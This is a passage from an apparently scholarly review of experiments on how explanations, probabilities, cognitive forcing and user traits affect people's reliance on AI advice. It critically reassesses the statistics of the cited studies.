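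The first version of the paper presented this as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance but not accuracy. In their August 2026 revision, Cohen and colleagues drop that framing and conclude that no form of support was consistently best. They report that the gap in recovery falls just short of statistical significance (p = .055, where the usual threshold is .05). The gap is large enough to take seriously, but an experiment with 20 people per group is too small to settle whether it is real.

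Even if the difference in accuracy is real, it would not always favour probabilities. Students with written explanations followed the AI's right answers more often than students with probabilities (84.2% against 75.8%), but they were slightly less accurate overall (57.0% against 60.5%) because the AI was wrong on 40% of the puzzles. If both groups kept the same rates with a better AI, written explanations would lead to more right answers once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time.

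The LSAT questions gave a very different result. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six:

| Support | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer alone** | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| **With language model's explanation** | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| **With expert's explanation** | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
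| **With probabilities** | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone, to well above the AI's own 60%. The paper reports the same test statistic for the advantages in accuracy and recovery, which may be a copying error, so the advantage in recovery is less certain.

The results may differ between the tasks because a written explanation suits a verbal argument better than a pattern of shapes. Another possible reason is that the probabilities were less useful on the LSAT, where the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. The two experiments also used different AI models, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

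Other recent experiments had results more like RAVEN's. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. People relied more on the AI's predictions when they saw explanations, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Their accuracy did not improve, and persuasive explanations made them slower.

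*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that relying more on AI advice can still improve accuracy. Its 240 participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw a separate recommendation for each type of data and a written explanation. Those who saw the extra information followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for the others, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong. But because most of the advice was right, following more of it raised their accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, which was still below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of it.

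Some researchers still treat greater reliance as a success in itself. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw counterfactual explanations that gave ranges, such as "if the floor area were between 120 and 140 square metres, the model would predict a higher price" (an invented example). Compared with people who saw no explanation, they made more accurate estimates and, when later given the choice, more often let the AI make the estimate for them. Röber and colleagues count that choice as evidence of trust and as a benefit of the explanation. Choosing the AI probably did help here, since people's own estimates tended to be worse, but by this measure it would also have counted as a success if the AI's estimates had been worse. The paper's claim that ranges are superior to other explanations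 is also too strong, because the results for ranges differed significantly only from those for no explanation.

### When the AI always has an answer

People can also rely on an AI by answering a question they would otherwise have left unanswered. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

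The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat that used prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

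Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fourth of the five experiments, these incentives reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.27 out of six to 4.53, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. They also declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while people with the same incentives but no AI declined 41%. By these figures, people with AI lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

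In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, as it does at the top of many search results. Without incentives, people who saw the AI's answer declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask for the AI's answer.

Because the advice was wrong by design, we cannot tell from these figures whether AI makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use. An assistant that was right on most of the questions would have raised accuracy, and answering instead of declining would then have been sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. They argue that deferring to such poor advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But a participant who had found chat assistants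 reliable in the past could reasonably have expected good advice here.

The experiments also compared advice with no advice. They did not test explanations, so they do not show whether a source or a stated probability would have made people more willing to decline.

### When users can check the answer, and when it is worth it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them check the AI's answer. For example, if an AI says which exit of a maze can be reached from the centre and draws the route, a user can see whether the route crosses a wall. A chart of what influenced an income prediction doesn't let the user check whether the prediction is correct.

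This account fits the difference between Cohen's two tasks fairly well. A student can compare each step of a written LSAT argument with the question, but to check a description of a shape puzzle she has to turn the words back into shapes. The account also fits some evidence on sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, while sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot linked its claims about a dataset to the data behind them. These links tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate, as a good check should, although the participants were rating claims instead of making decisions with them.

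People can still miss an AI's errors when they have material for checking its answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information for judging whether an AI's answers about an article were correct. Participants judged between 80.8% and 85.7% of the answers correctly, depending on the kind of information, though the differences could have been due to chance (p = .08).

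Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of working through a problem against what they would gain by getting it right. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a right answer earns ten cents, and a check that catches every error takes 30 seconds, each check gains one cent on average, or $1.20 an hour. A crowd worker who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere would do better to accept the answer and move on. If an error would cost $1,000, the same check would be worth $100 on average.

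Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. They varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of using the explanation and how much people could earn, and all three affected overreliance. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer to a hard maze much easier to check. These experiments support the theory more strongly than fitting it to old results would, because almost any failure of an explanation could be blamed afterwards on the effort of using it.

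The effect of money in Marcoccia's experiments also fits this account, as do two studies described in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025). In the two studies, people often relied on advice appropriately in easy decisions but became much more overreliant in hard ones. A recommendation alone does little to make a hard problem easier to check, so people who are unsure have little choice but to accept it.

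The two accounts imply different designs. If people cannot check an answer, paying them more or making them slow down will not help much. If they can check but don't bother, making the check quicker or raising the stakes might help. Neither account requires that users differ, although the effort of checking could well depend on a person's skill.

### Advice on request

Designers can also change when people see advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one experiment, 80 people saw its answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the rest. They requested it 26.5% of the time, and followed it more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically. Their overall accuracy was about the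 same either way.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer. For half of the pairs they also saw a similarity rating, such as 25%, where anything above 60% counted as a match. For the other half they could request the rating, which they did for 12.6% of the pairs. When they requested it, they followed the AI less. They made more mistakes when the AI was right and fewer when it was wrong, but only the increase was statistically significant. The AI was wrong on three of every 40 pairs, so there were few chances to see a benefit.

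It is also unclear whether the rating caused any of this. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for it when they already doubted the AI's answer. If so, they might have rejected that answer anyway. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between all the pairs with automatic ratings and all the pairs with ratings on request, which is the fairer comparison.

In a third experiment, 86 people decided first, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their right answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when it rightly contradicted them. In about a quarter of the AI's errors, the person had already made the same mistake and so got no warning. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's, but not significantly better than when people saw its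 answer from the start.

To improve on an AI this accurate, a person has to be more than 12 times as likely to override its advice when it is wrong as when it is right. A design that makes people more sceptical of all the advice will rarely achieve that. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a similar problem with a language model's advice. They gave 400 people LSAT questions and asked them to estimate quantities in images. Three ways of modifying the advice reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

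### Showing how reliable the AI is on similar cases

A warning could work better than general scepticism if it appeared mainly when the AI was wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 people, who judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of them. To find where the AI tended to fail, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, on its past successes and failures. The tree placed each new case in a group of similar ones, and participants could see how often the AI had been right about that group, in a message such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

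| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 78.0% |
| **AI's answer** | 79.0% |
| **Answer and overall accuracy (80%)** | 79.6% |
| **Answer and confidence in this case** | 82.5% |
| **Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases** | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and both slightly exceeded the AI's 80% accuracy. But the group that saw accuracy on similar cases was only 2.5 points ahead of the group that saw only the AI's answer, a difference that could easily be chance with about 50 people in each group.

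Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information showed low values for four and misleadingly high values for the other four. People who saw either kind of information followed the AI less on the first four and more on the others, so the information helped them only when it was right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people also rejected accurate advice when the AI's stated confidence was low or poorly matched to its real accuracy.

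*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 272-person study to recommend that medical systems show doctors how well they have done on similar cases. The paper describes this information as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident", but the study's results do not support that. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw this information followed the AI's errors more often than people who saw only its answer, and slightly but not significantly less often than people who saw confidence scores. No participant took part as a doctor.

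### What these experiments can show about present-day assistants

These experimenters usually assigned support at random, so they can show that a change to the screen caused a change in behaviour. But they also decided how often the AI would be wrong, so their results don't show how often present-day assistants mislead people. Cohen and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for their written RAVEN explanations, and selected puzzles to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash), all three got the hardest question wrong but often got the others right.

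Better models could change which design is best. If the AI in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had been right 95% of the time, and people had still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, the fuller support would have raised their accuracy by about nine points instead of five. But those rates might change. Kokje and colleagues cite research in which people followed an AI more when it was more accurate, even though nobody had told them its accuracy.

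Small payments and short sessions also limit the experiments. A participant who can lose only ten cents has little reason to check an answer, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how careless people are when a mistake would matter. They may also miss habits that take months to form. Zhang and Reicherts report that overreliance grew with repeated use, even in short sessions spread over a longer period.

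Most participants also saw fixed advice, whereas users of a chat assistant can ask for a source, question a step or describe their own plan first. Zhang and Reicherts compared two assistants for choosing investment funds. One recommended funds, and the other asked people for their plan and then commented on it. People using the second assistant built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, but they were evenly split on which assistant they preferred.

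Many of the things people now ask assistants to write or design have no single right answer. In Vaccaro's meta-analysis, only about 10% of the results came from tasks in which people created something, and about 85% from choices between fixed options. On creative tasks, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (effect size 0.19), but the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. The laboratory evidence on explanations is strongest for choices with a known right answer, such as making a diagnosis or matching faces, and much weaker for tasks such as writing an essay or a business plan.

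## Studies that measure users' traits and look for differences

An explanation that leaves a group's average accuracy unchanged might help half its members and mislead the rest. The simplest way to look for such differences is to give everyone the same support, measure their traits with questionnaires, and check whether the traits predict how people respond to it. Nimmo and colleagues and Khadar and colleagues each did this with 149 people recruited online, and both found that traits predicted very little.

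### Reviewing comments flagged as toxic

Participants in Nimmo's study acted as moderators at a social media company. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of 100 comments that an AI had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Each comment came with the AI's confidence and highlights on the words that counted most towards the label. Participants could accept the label or change it, correct the weight of a word, or add a word that the AI had missed. Before the task, they rated their experience with AI and answered the ten-item personality questionnaire, with two questions for each of the Big Five traits.

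The researchers then looked at four outcomes:

- engagement, meaning how actively people looked for the AI's mistakes
- perceived understanding, a single rating from 1 to 5
- actual understanding, a test of 12 questions worth up to 15 points, for example on what a word's weight means and which label the AI would give
- trust, the sum of eight ratings, from 8 to 40

The researchers used multiple regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one trait when the others stay the same. Traits accounted for at most about 5% of the differences between people in engagement, perceived understanding and trust. For actual understanding, personality and age together accounted for about 11% (an adjusted R² of 0.111, which corrects for the number of traits in the model). Only age and openness were significant predictors, with older and more open participants scoring lower.

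Scores were 0.055 points lower for each extra year of age. A 60-year-old would score about 1.7 points lower than a 30-year-old with the same personality, with a margin of error for that difference from about 0.5 to 2.8 points. The average score was about 11 out of 15. Scores were also 0.47 points lower for each extra point on the seven-point openness scale.

Nimmo and colleagues doubt the result for openness because the ten-item questionnaire measures that trait less reliably than the others, and because they found it strange that more open people also seemed to trust the AI less. The result for age is more reliable, but it may have little to do with explanations. Some of the test questions were about using the software, such as how to add a word or adjust a weight, so older participants may have been slower to learn an unfamiliar program in 20 minutes. A comparison group that used the same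 program without explanations could have settled this, but the study had none.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that personalisation by fine-grained traits may well be the "rabbit hole" of their paper's subtitle. They argue that researchers study age, gender and personality partly because these are easy to collect and because earlier papers did so. They add that a questionnaire is worth filling in only for a system that someone will use repeatedly, and that designers don't yet know what to change for an older user. They would rather see researchers work on larger differences, such as those between data scientists, subject experts and regulators, and on good interaction design for everyone.

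They go too far when they suggest that lay users may be more alike than different. Their published coefficients imply that scores for actual understanding had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so roughly a third of participants scored further than that from the average. Some of that spread is luck in answering 12 questions, but people probably did differ a good deal in how well they understood the system, even though age, gender, personality and experience with AI did not predict it.

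The correlation between participants' perceived and actual understanding of the system was 0.01, so those who said they understood it did no better on the test than those who said they did not. A designer who wants to give confused users extra help would do better to test them on the system than to ask whether they understand it or give them a personality questionnaire.

### Judging incomes alone and then with AI

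Khadar and colleagues set out to check Nimmo's findings with better measures, including the longer personality questionnaire and the test of AI knowledge. Participants in their income task first decided alone, so the researchers could also see what each person changed after getting help.

The researchers chose all eight profiles from near the model's decision boundary, where its prediction could easily have gone either way, so that the AI's accuracy would not hide differences between people. On average, participants changed 34% of their answers. They relied on the AI inappropriately in 22% of cases, either by switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one or by keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right.

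The researchers again found almost nothing with ordinary linear models. When they analysed demographics, experience and personality separately, the closest to a significant result was a link between gender and the change in trust (p = .05). When they analysed all the characteristics together, people who did better on the AI test were slightly more confident in the AI. Someone who got all ten questions right would rate their confidence about half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 6, than someone who got five right.

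The researchers then tried generalised additive models. In a linear model, every extra point of a trait has the same effect. If very careless and very careful people both lacked confidence, while people in between had plenty, the best-fitting straight line would be flat, and the model would show no effect of carefulness. An additive model fits a smooth curve for each trait, penalising curves that bend too much, and adds the heights of the curves to make its prediction. It can also fit a surface for two characteristics at once, so that the effect of neuroticism, for example, can depend on how many hours a person has spent on machine learning.

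These models found several relationships. Confidence rose with conscientiousness, then dipped, then rose a little again. The change in trust depended on a combination of neuroticism and hours of experience, and the change in confidence on a combination of openness and hours. But the models did well only for what people felt:

| Outcome | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| **Change in trust in the AI** | 0.260 |
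| **Change in confidence in own answers** | 0.229 |
| **Confidence in the AI's answers** | 0.215 |
| **Share of answers changed** | 0.002 |
| **Inappropriate reliance** | −0.007 |

An adjusted R² around zero means that the model predicts no better than guessing the average for everyone. Even when the model allowed for curved relationships and combined effects, users' characteristics did not predict whether they relied on the AI when they should have, which is the outcome that matters most for improving decisions.

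The results for trust and confidence also need replication. The five full models contain 70 terms, 14 in each. If no characteristic had any effect, about three or four terms would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. Twelve did, which suggests that some of the relationships may be real, but there is no way to tell which. None would pass a standard correction for 70 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.0007, because the smallest was 0.003.

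Flexible curves make the problem worse, because they can follow the quirks of 149 particular people. The surface for openness and hours of experience was about as complex as a model with eight adjustable parameters. Khadar and colleagues describe several of the results as intuitive, but they offered their explanations after seeing the data. They suggest, for instance, that neuroticism could make the change in trust better or worse, depending on whether a person doubts AI or herself. That explanation would have fitted a result in either direction. A proper check would use the same curves, without refitting them, to predict the trust and confidence of new participants.

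Participants also described in their own words how they had decided. Working alone, they mostly relied on education, hours and occupation, and used intuition or personal experience to judge them. With the AI, they compared its opinion with their own, and about as many looked at its answer first as decided for themselves first. One participant deferred to the AI because it had learned from "a lot more data than I have ever seen", while another took its answers "with a grain of salt".

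Khadar and colleagues found that people with more experience of machine learning were more likely to say they leaned towards the AI's opinion (correlations of about 0.3), on profiles where the AI was right only half the time. This fits poorly with the researchers' interpretation of these answers as a sign that experienced people took a more balanced approach.

Khadar and colleagues blame the field's mixed results on measurement. They point out that earlier studies tended to find effects of traits when explanations taught people something or accompanied recommendations such as songs, but not when explanations supported a decision. They recommend studying these uses separately, following people over months, and recording what users do instead of relying on a few stable traits.

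### Different traits in different studies

Khadar's study comes closest to replicating Nimmo's. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 measured some of the same traits in different tasks, and their results are not very consistent.

*How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that more agreeable people were more likely to follow a language model's advice. But more agreeable people relied less on the chat assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment that varied the assistant's warmth and how closely it fitted its replies to the user's situation. In *Trust in machines*, extraversion was the trait that predicted people's initial trust, but it made no significant difference to trust in Nimmo's study.

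Knowledge of AI does not predict reliance any more consistently. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people who rated their own AI literacy highly relied more on the assistant, although they thought it less competent. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who knew more about AI's limitations relied on the AI slightly less. Both findings could be true, because self-rated literacy partly measures confidence, as *Personalized to Persuade* suggests.

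Gender made no difference in Nimmo's study. In their house-price experiment, Röber and colleagues found notable gender differences that education and knowledge of AI did not explain. They had not measured personality or anxiety about AI, so they could not say what caused the differences. Unmeasured characteristics can also make personality seem to have an effect. In one study covered by the review of developers, most effects of the Big Five personality traits disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, although Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, still had an effect.

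Surveys about AI in general can show much stronger links between personality and trust. In *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, about 500 people fell into three personality profiles, which accounted for about 14% of the differences in their trust in generative AI. Nimmo and colleagues found no reliable link. The survey was larger, which would make a real link easier to detect, but its participants rated their trust in a whole technology, not in one program they had just used. They also rated their own personalities, so anyone who tends to pick high numbers would help create a correlation. A general inclination to trust AI may have little influence on whether someone accepts a particular wrong answer.

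### How much the studies could have missed

A study of 149 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23 between a trait and an outcome, but only about a 23% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Nimmo and colleagues planned their sample carefully and acknowledge that they could have missed very small effects. They calculated that their study could reliably detect an effect size of 0.15, which on the scale usually used for regression means traits that together explain about 13% of the differences between people in the outcome. The study would have had about a 50% chance of missing traits that together explained 5%.

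Many studies of explanations are even smaller. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, which had an average of 95 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Small studies often fail to detect real effects, and they tend to overestimate the effects that reach statistical significance. This alone could make a different trait seem to matter in each study.

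Correlations this small would be little use for tailoring anyway. If a trait correlated at 0.1 with understanding, a system that used it to guess whether someone would score above or below average would be right about 53% of the time. Designers therefore lose very little if a study misses such a trait, unless the true relationship is much stronger and poor measurement has hidden it.

Short questionnaires can hide relationships because their scores are noisy. Suppose half the variation in a two-question openness score reflects the trait and half is noise. A true correlation of 0.3 with an outcome would then appear as about 0.21, which a study of 149 people could easily miss. Khadar and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by using 44 questions, and they still found no effect of personality in their linear models. The ten-item questionnaire is therefore unlikely to be the main reason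 Nimmo and colleagues found so little.

But Khadar's measure of inappropriate reliance was very noisy, because it came from only eight decisions per participant. If every participant had had the same 22% chance of going wrong on each profile, luck alone would have produced scores with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual figure was 14. Luck produces somewhat less variation when some profiles are harder than others, so there may have been real differences between people, but traits could have predicted little of the variation in scores. With 80 decisions each, luck would have contributed only about five points, and lasting differences would have been much easier to see.

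The borderline profiles probably added to the noise. Khadar and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may have been so hard that people answered more or less at random. They propose using cases where the AI's confidence is low but the difficulty for people ranges from easy to hard, even if researchers have to invent the AI's answers. They also acknowledge that participants may have noticed they were judging the same eight profiles twice, and that some may have repeated their earlier answers without much thought.

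The choice of participants also narrowed the range of AI knowledge in the study. Of the 252 people who took the first questionnaire, the researchers kept only those who got at least half of the AI questions right and went on to finish the study. People who know almost nothing about AI might have used the charts very differently, but the study could not test this. In Nimmo's study, by contrast, no participant rated their experience with AI above 6 out of 10, so it cannot show how experts would have fared.

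### What a single kind of explanation cannot reveal

Larger samples and better questionnaires would not fix the main limitation. Nimmo and colleagues showed everyone highlighted words, and Khadar and colleagues showed everyone SHAP charts. Neither study could find out whether some users would have done better with something else. Take these invented accuracies for two ways of explaining a toxicity label:

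| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted words** | 70% | 70% |
| **Similar comments with known labels** | 65% | 80% |

Seeing similar comments would raise older users' accuracy by ten points and lower younger users' accuracy by five. A researcher who tested only highlighted words would find no link between age and accuracy, and might therefore advise against tailoring by age.

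It would be a mistake to tailor explanations just because a trait predicts how well people do. Even if Nimmo and colleagues had found that personality strongly predicted understanding, the same explanation might still have been best for everyone. A study that tests only one kind of explanation cannot show whether different kinds work best for different people.

Nimmo's results are therefore weaker evidence against tailoring than the phrase "rabbit hole" suggests, but they are still some evidence. In the invented example, the two age groups do equally well with the one explanation the researcher tested. That could easily happen with a single trait, but it would be a bigger coincidence if many traits strongly affected how people use explanations and hardly any showed an effect in either study.

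Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, varied the explanation. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. Participants either worked without AI, saw an AI's answer with its confidence and overall accuracy, or saw the same information with one of four explanations: similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. They also measured participants' need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) and split them into high and low scorers.

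High and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how hard they found the task. The accuracy result is fairly precise. If low scorers were right 60% of the time, the margin of error would put high scorers between 56% and 65%. Both groups said the facts about the applicant mattered most to them, followed by the explanation and then the AI's answer and confidence.

But those tests compared the two groups across forms of support. Finding out whether each group has its own best form is much harder, because it means testing whether the difference between the groups changes from one form to another. Only about 48 people, 24 from each group, received each form of support. By a rough calculation, the study had a good chance of detecting such a change only if one explanation helped high scorers about 20 percentage points more than low scorers. The paper nonetheless concludes that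 its findings underscore the importance of tailoring explanations to users' personality traits. The findings do not support that conclusion, though they do not rule it out.

Earlier results for need for cognition were mixed too. Cau and Spano describe a 2019 study of music recommendations in which explanations raised the confidence of people with low need for cognition and lowered it for people with high need. A 2020 follow-up by the same group did not find that the trait affected how people perceived explanations. However, people in the 2019 study had to open the explanations themselves, while the 2020 study always showed them. The trait may matter mainly when people have to choose whether to make an effort, or the first result may have been due to chance.

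Two smaller studies report that the effect of an explanation's format does depend on the user. In *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that cognitive style, a person's habitual way of processing information, affected the decisions people made with different formats. Farmer and Ho (2025), in *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, used a geography-guessing task and found that users' openness and experience changed how well different formats helped people and AI together outperform either alone. They suggest tailoring explanations accordingly, but one format could still be best for everyone even if its advantage varies between users.

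The same approach works for an assistant's manner. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used prompts to make AI agents act high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits, assigned these levels at random, and measured the personality of the people who worked with the agents. This let them estimate whether a style helped some people more than others. The paper notes that the researchers randomised only the AI's style. If anxious people worked better with a calm agent, the reason might be their anxiety or something that often accompanies it, such as inexperience. A designer could still use the finding for similar users, but it might not hold in a group where anxious people were not also inexperienced.

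## Experiments on which people benefit from which explanation

To find out whether different users do best with different forms of support, researchers have to give people several forms and compare the results within each group of users. Much of this work concerns need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, because working through an explanation takes effort. Other researchers have compared people with more and less skill at a task. A few have adapted an explanation to one kind of user and tested whether it works better for those users.

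### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that people form a general view of how good the AI is and rarely examine each explanation. People may even take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, better explanations will not help much unless something makes people read them. The researchers borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" encourage doctors to question their first idea.

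Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to make it healthier. They chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained each one by giving its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

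Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other designs used cognitive forcing:

- people decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
- people waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

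The analysis covered 199 people, including some who worked without AI for part of the study. The researchers excluded another 49 because more than half of their answers included ingredients that were not on the plate. This removed many of the people who made the least effort, which matters in a study of motivation.

When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, and forcing reduced this to 48%. Forcing also raised how often people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

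Across all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference compared with ordinary explanations. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with ordinary explanations and 42% without AI. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered people's success on the meals it got right from about 72% to 67%. This small loss cancelled out the large gain on the meals the AI got wrong because there were fewer of them. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would make them slightly less accurate overall than ordinary explanations.

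### Who gained from forcing

Participants also answered four questions about need for cognition, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low scorers. This is what each group did when the AI was wrong:

| Ingredient chosen | High scorers, ordinary explanations | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, ordinary explanations | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right one** | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
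| **AI's wrong one** | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| **Another wrong one** | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefited high scorers. They point to a stricter measure, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right. Forcing raised this share from 2% to 11% among high scorers, which was statistically significant, and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, which was not. But significance in only one group does not show that the gains differ. The paper reports no direct test of the difference, and a rough calculation from its published statistics gives a p-value of about .15. The two groups gained almost equally in finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 points).

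Low scorers with ordinary explanations followed the AI's wrong advice much less often than high scorers did, but they were no better at finding the right ingredient, because they often picked a different wrong one.

High scorers trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89 out of 5) and liked them less, while low scorers rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people with low need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing and tolerate it. That would be a crossover if high scorers did better with milder forcing, but the experiment did not compare strict and mild forcing for each group. Both groups handled the AI's errors better with forcing, but neither did significantly better or worse over all the meals.

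Need for cognition may also have been a proxy for skill. Across all the meals, high scorers with AI got the whole swap right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers with AI. Making people think for longer helps only if they know enough about food to work out the answer.

### Explanations without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested whether people learn from the explanations they see. Participants judged which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned.

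The researchers scored learning as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% to 70% right gained 20 of a possible 50 points, for a score of 0.4. In three experiments, each with a different form of AI support, they compared learning from the AI with learning from two kinds of feedback. One showed only whether an answer was right, and the other also included the relevant fact.

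| AI support | Improvement while helped | Learning from AI | Learning from right/wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| **Decide first, then see both** | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| **Explanation only** | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of support helped people while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than right/wrong feedback. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. A person who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to work out which meal this favours, a step she can skip if the AI has already named the meal.

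More surprisingly, people did not learn when they decided before seeing the AI's answer. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that cognitive forcing may reduce overreliance by making people consult their own knowledge, without making them combine it with the AI's. A person who has already chosen can accept or reject the AI's answer without reading the reason.

The simulated AI was always right, so these experiments cannot show whether people would notice a misleading explanation. The researchers also tested learning only within a single short session. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design but to the recommended answer in the other AI designs, so some of the extra learning may have come from the arrows.

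People with high need for cognition learned more from explanations alone (0.388) than people with low need for cognition (0.255, p = .02). The groups did not differ significantly with either kind of feedback. People with low need for cognition still seem to have gained something from explanations alone, since participants as a whole scored only 0.138 with right/wrong feedback in the first run of that experiment. Explanations alone could therefore be the best AI support for both groups, even if people with high need for cognition gain more from them.

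The results weakly suggest a crossover if feedback counts as an option. Participants overall scored 0.320 when they received feedback with the fact. If both groups were close to that average, high scorers learned more from the explanation alone and low scorers learned more from the feedback. Gajos and Mamykina did not test this pattern. It would also be of limited use outside training, because nobody can give immediate feedback on a decision whose right answer is unknown.

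### Where later results agree and disagree

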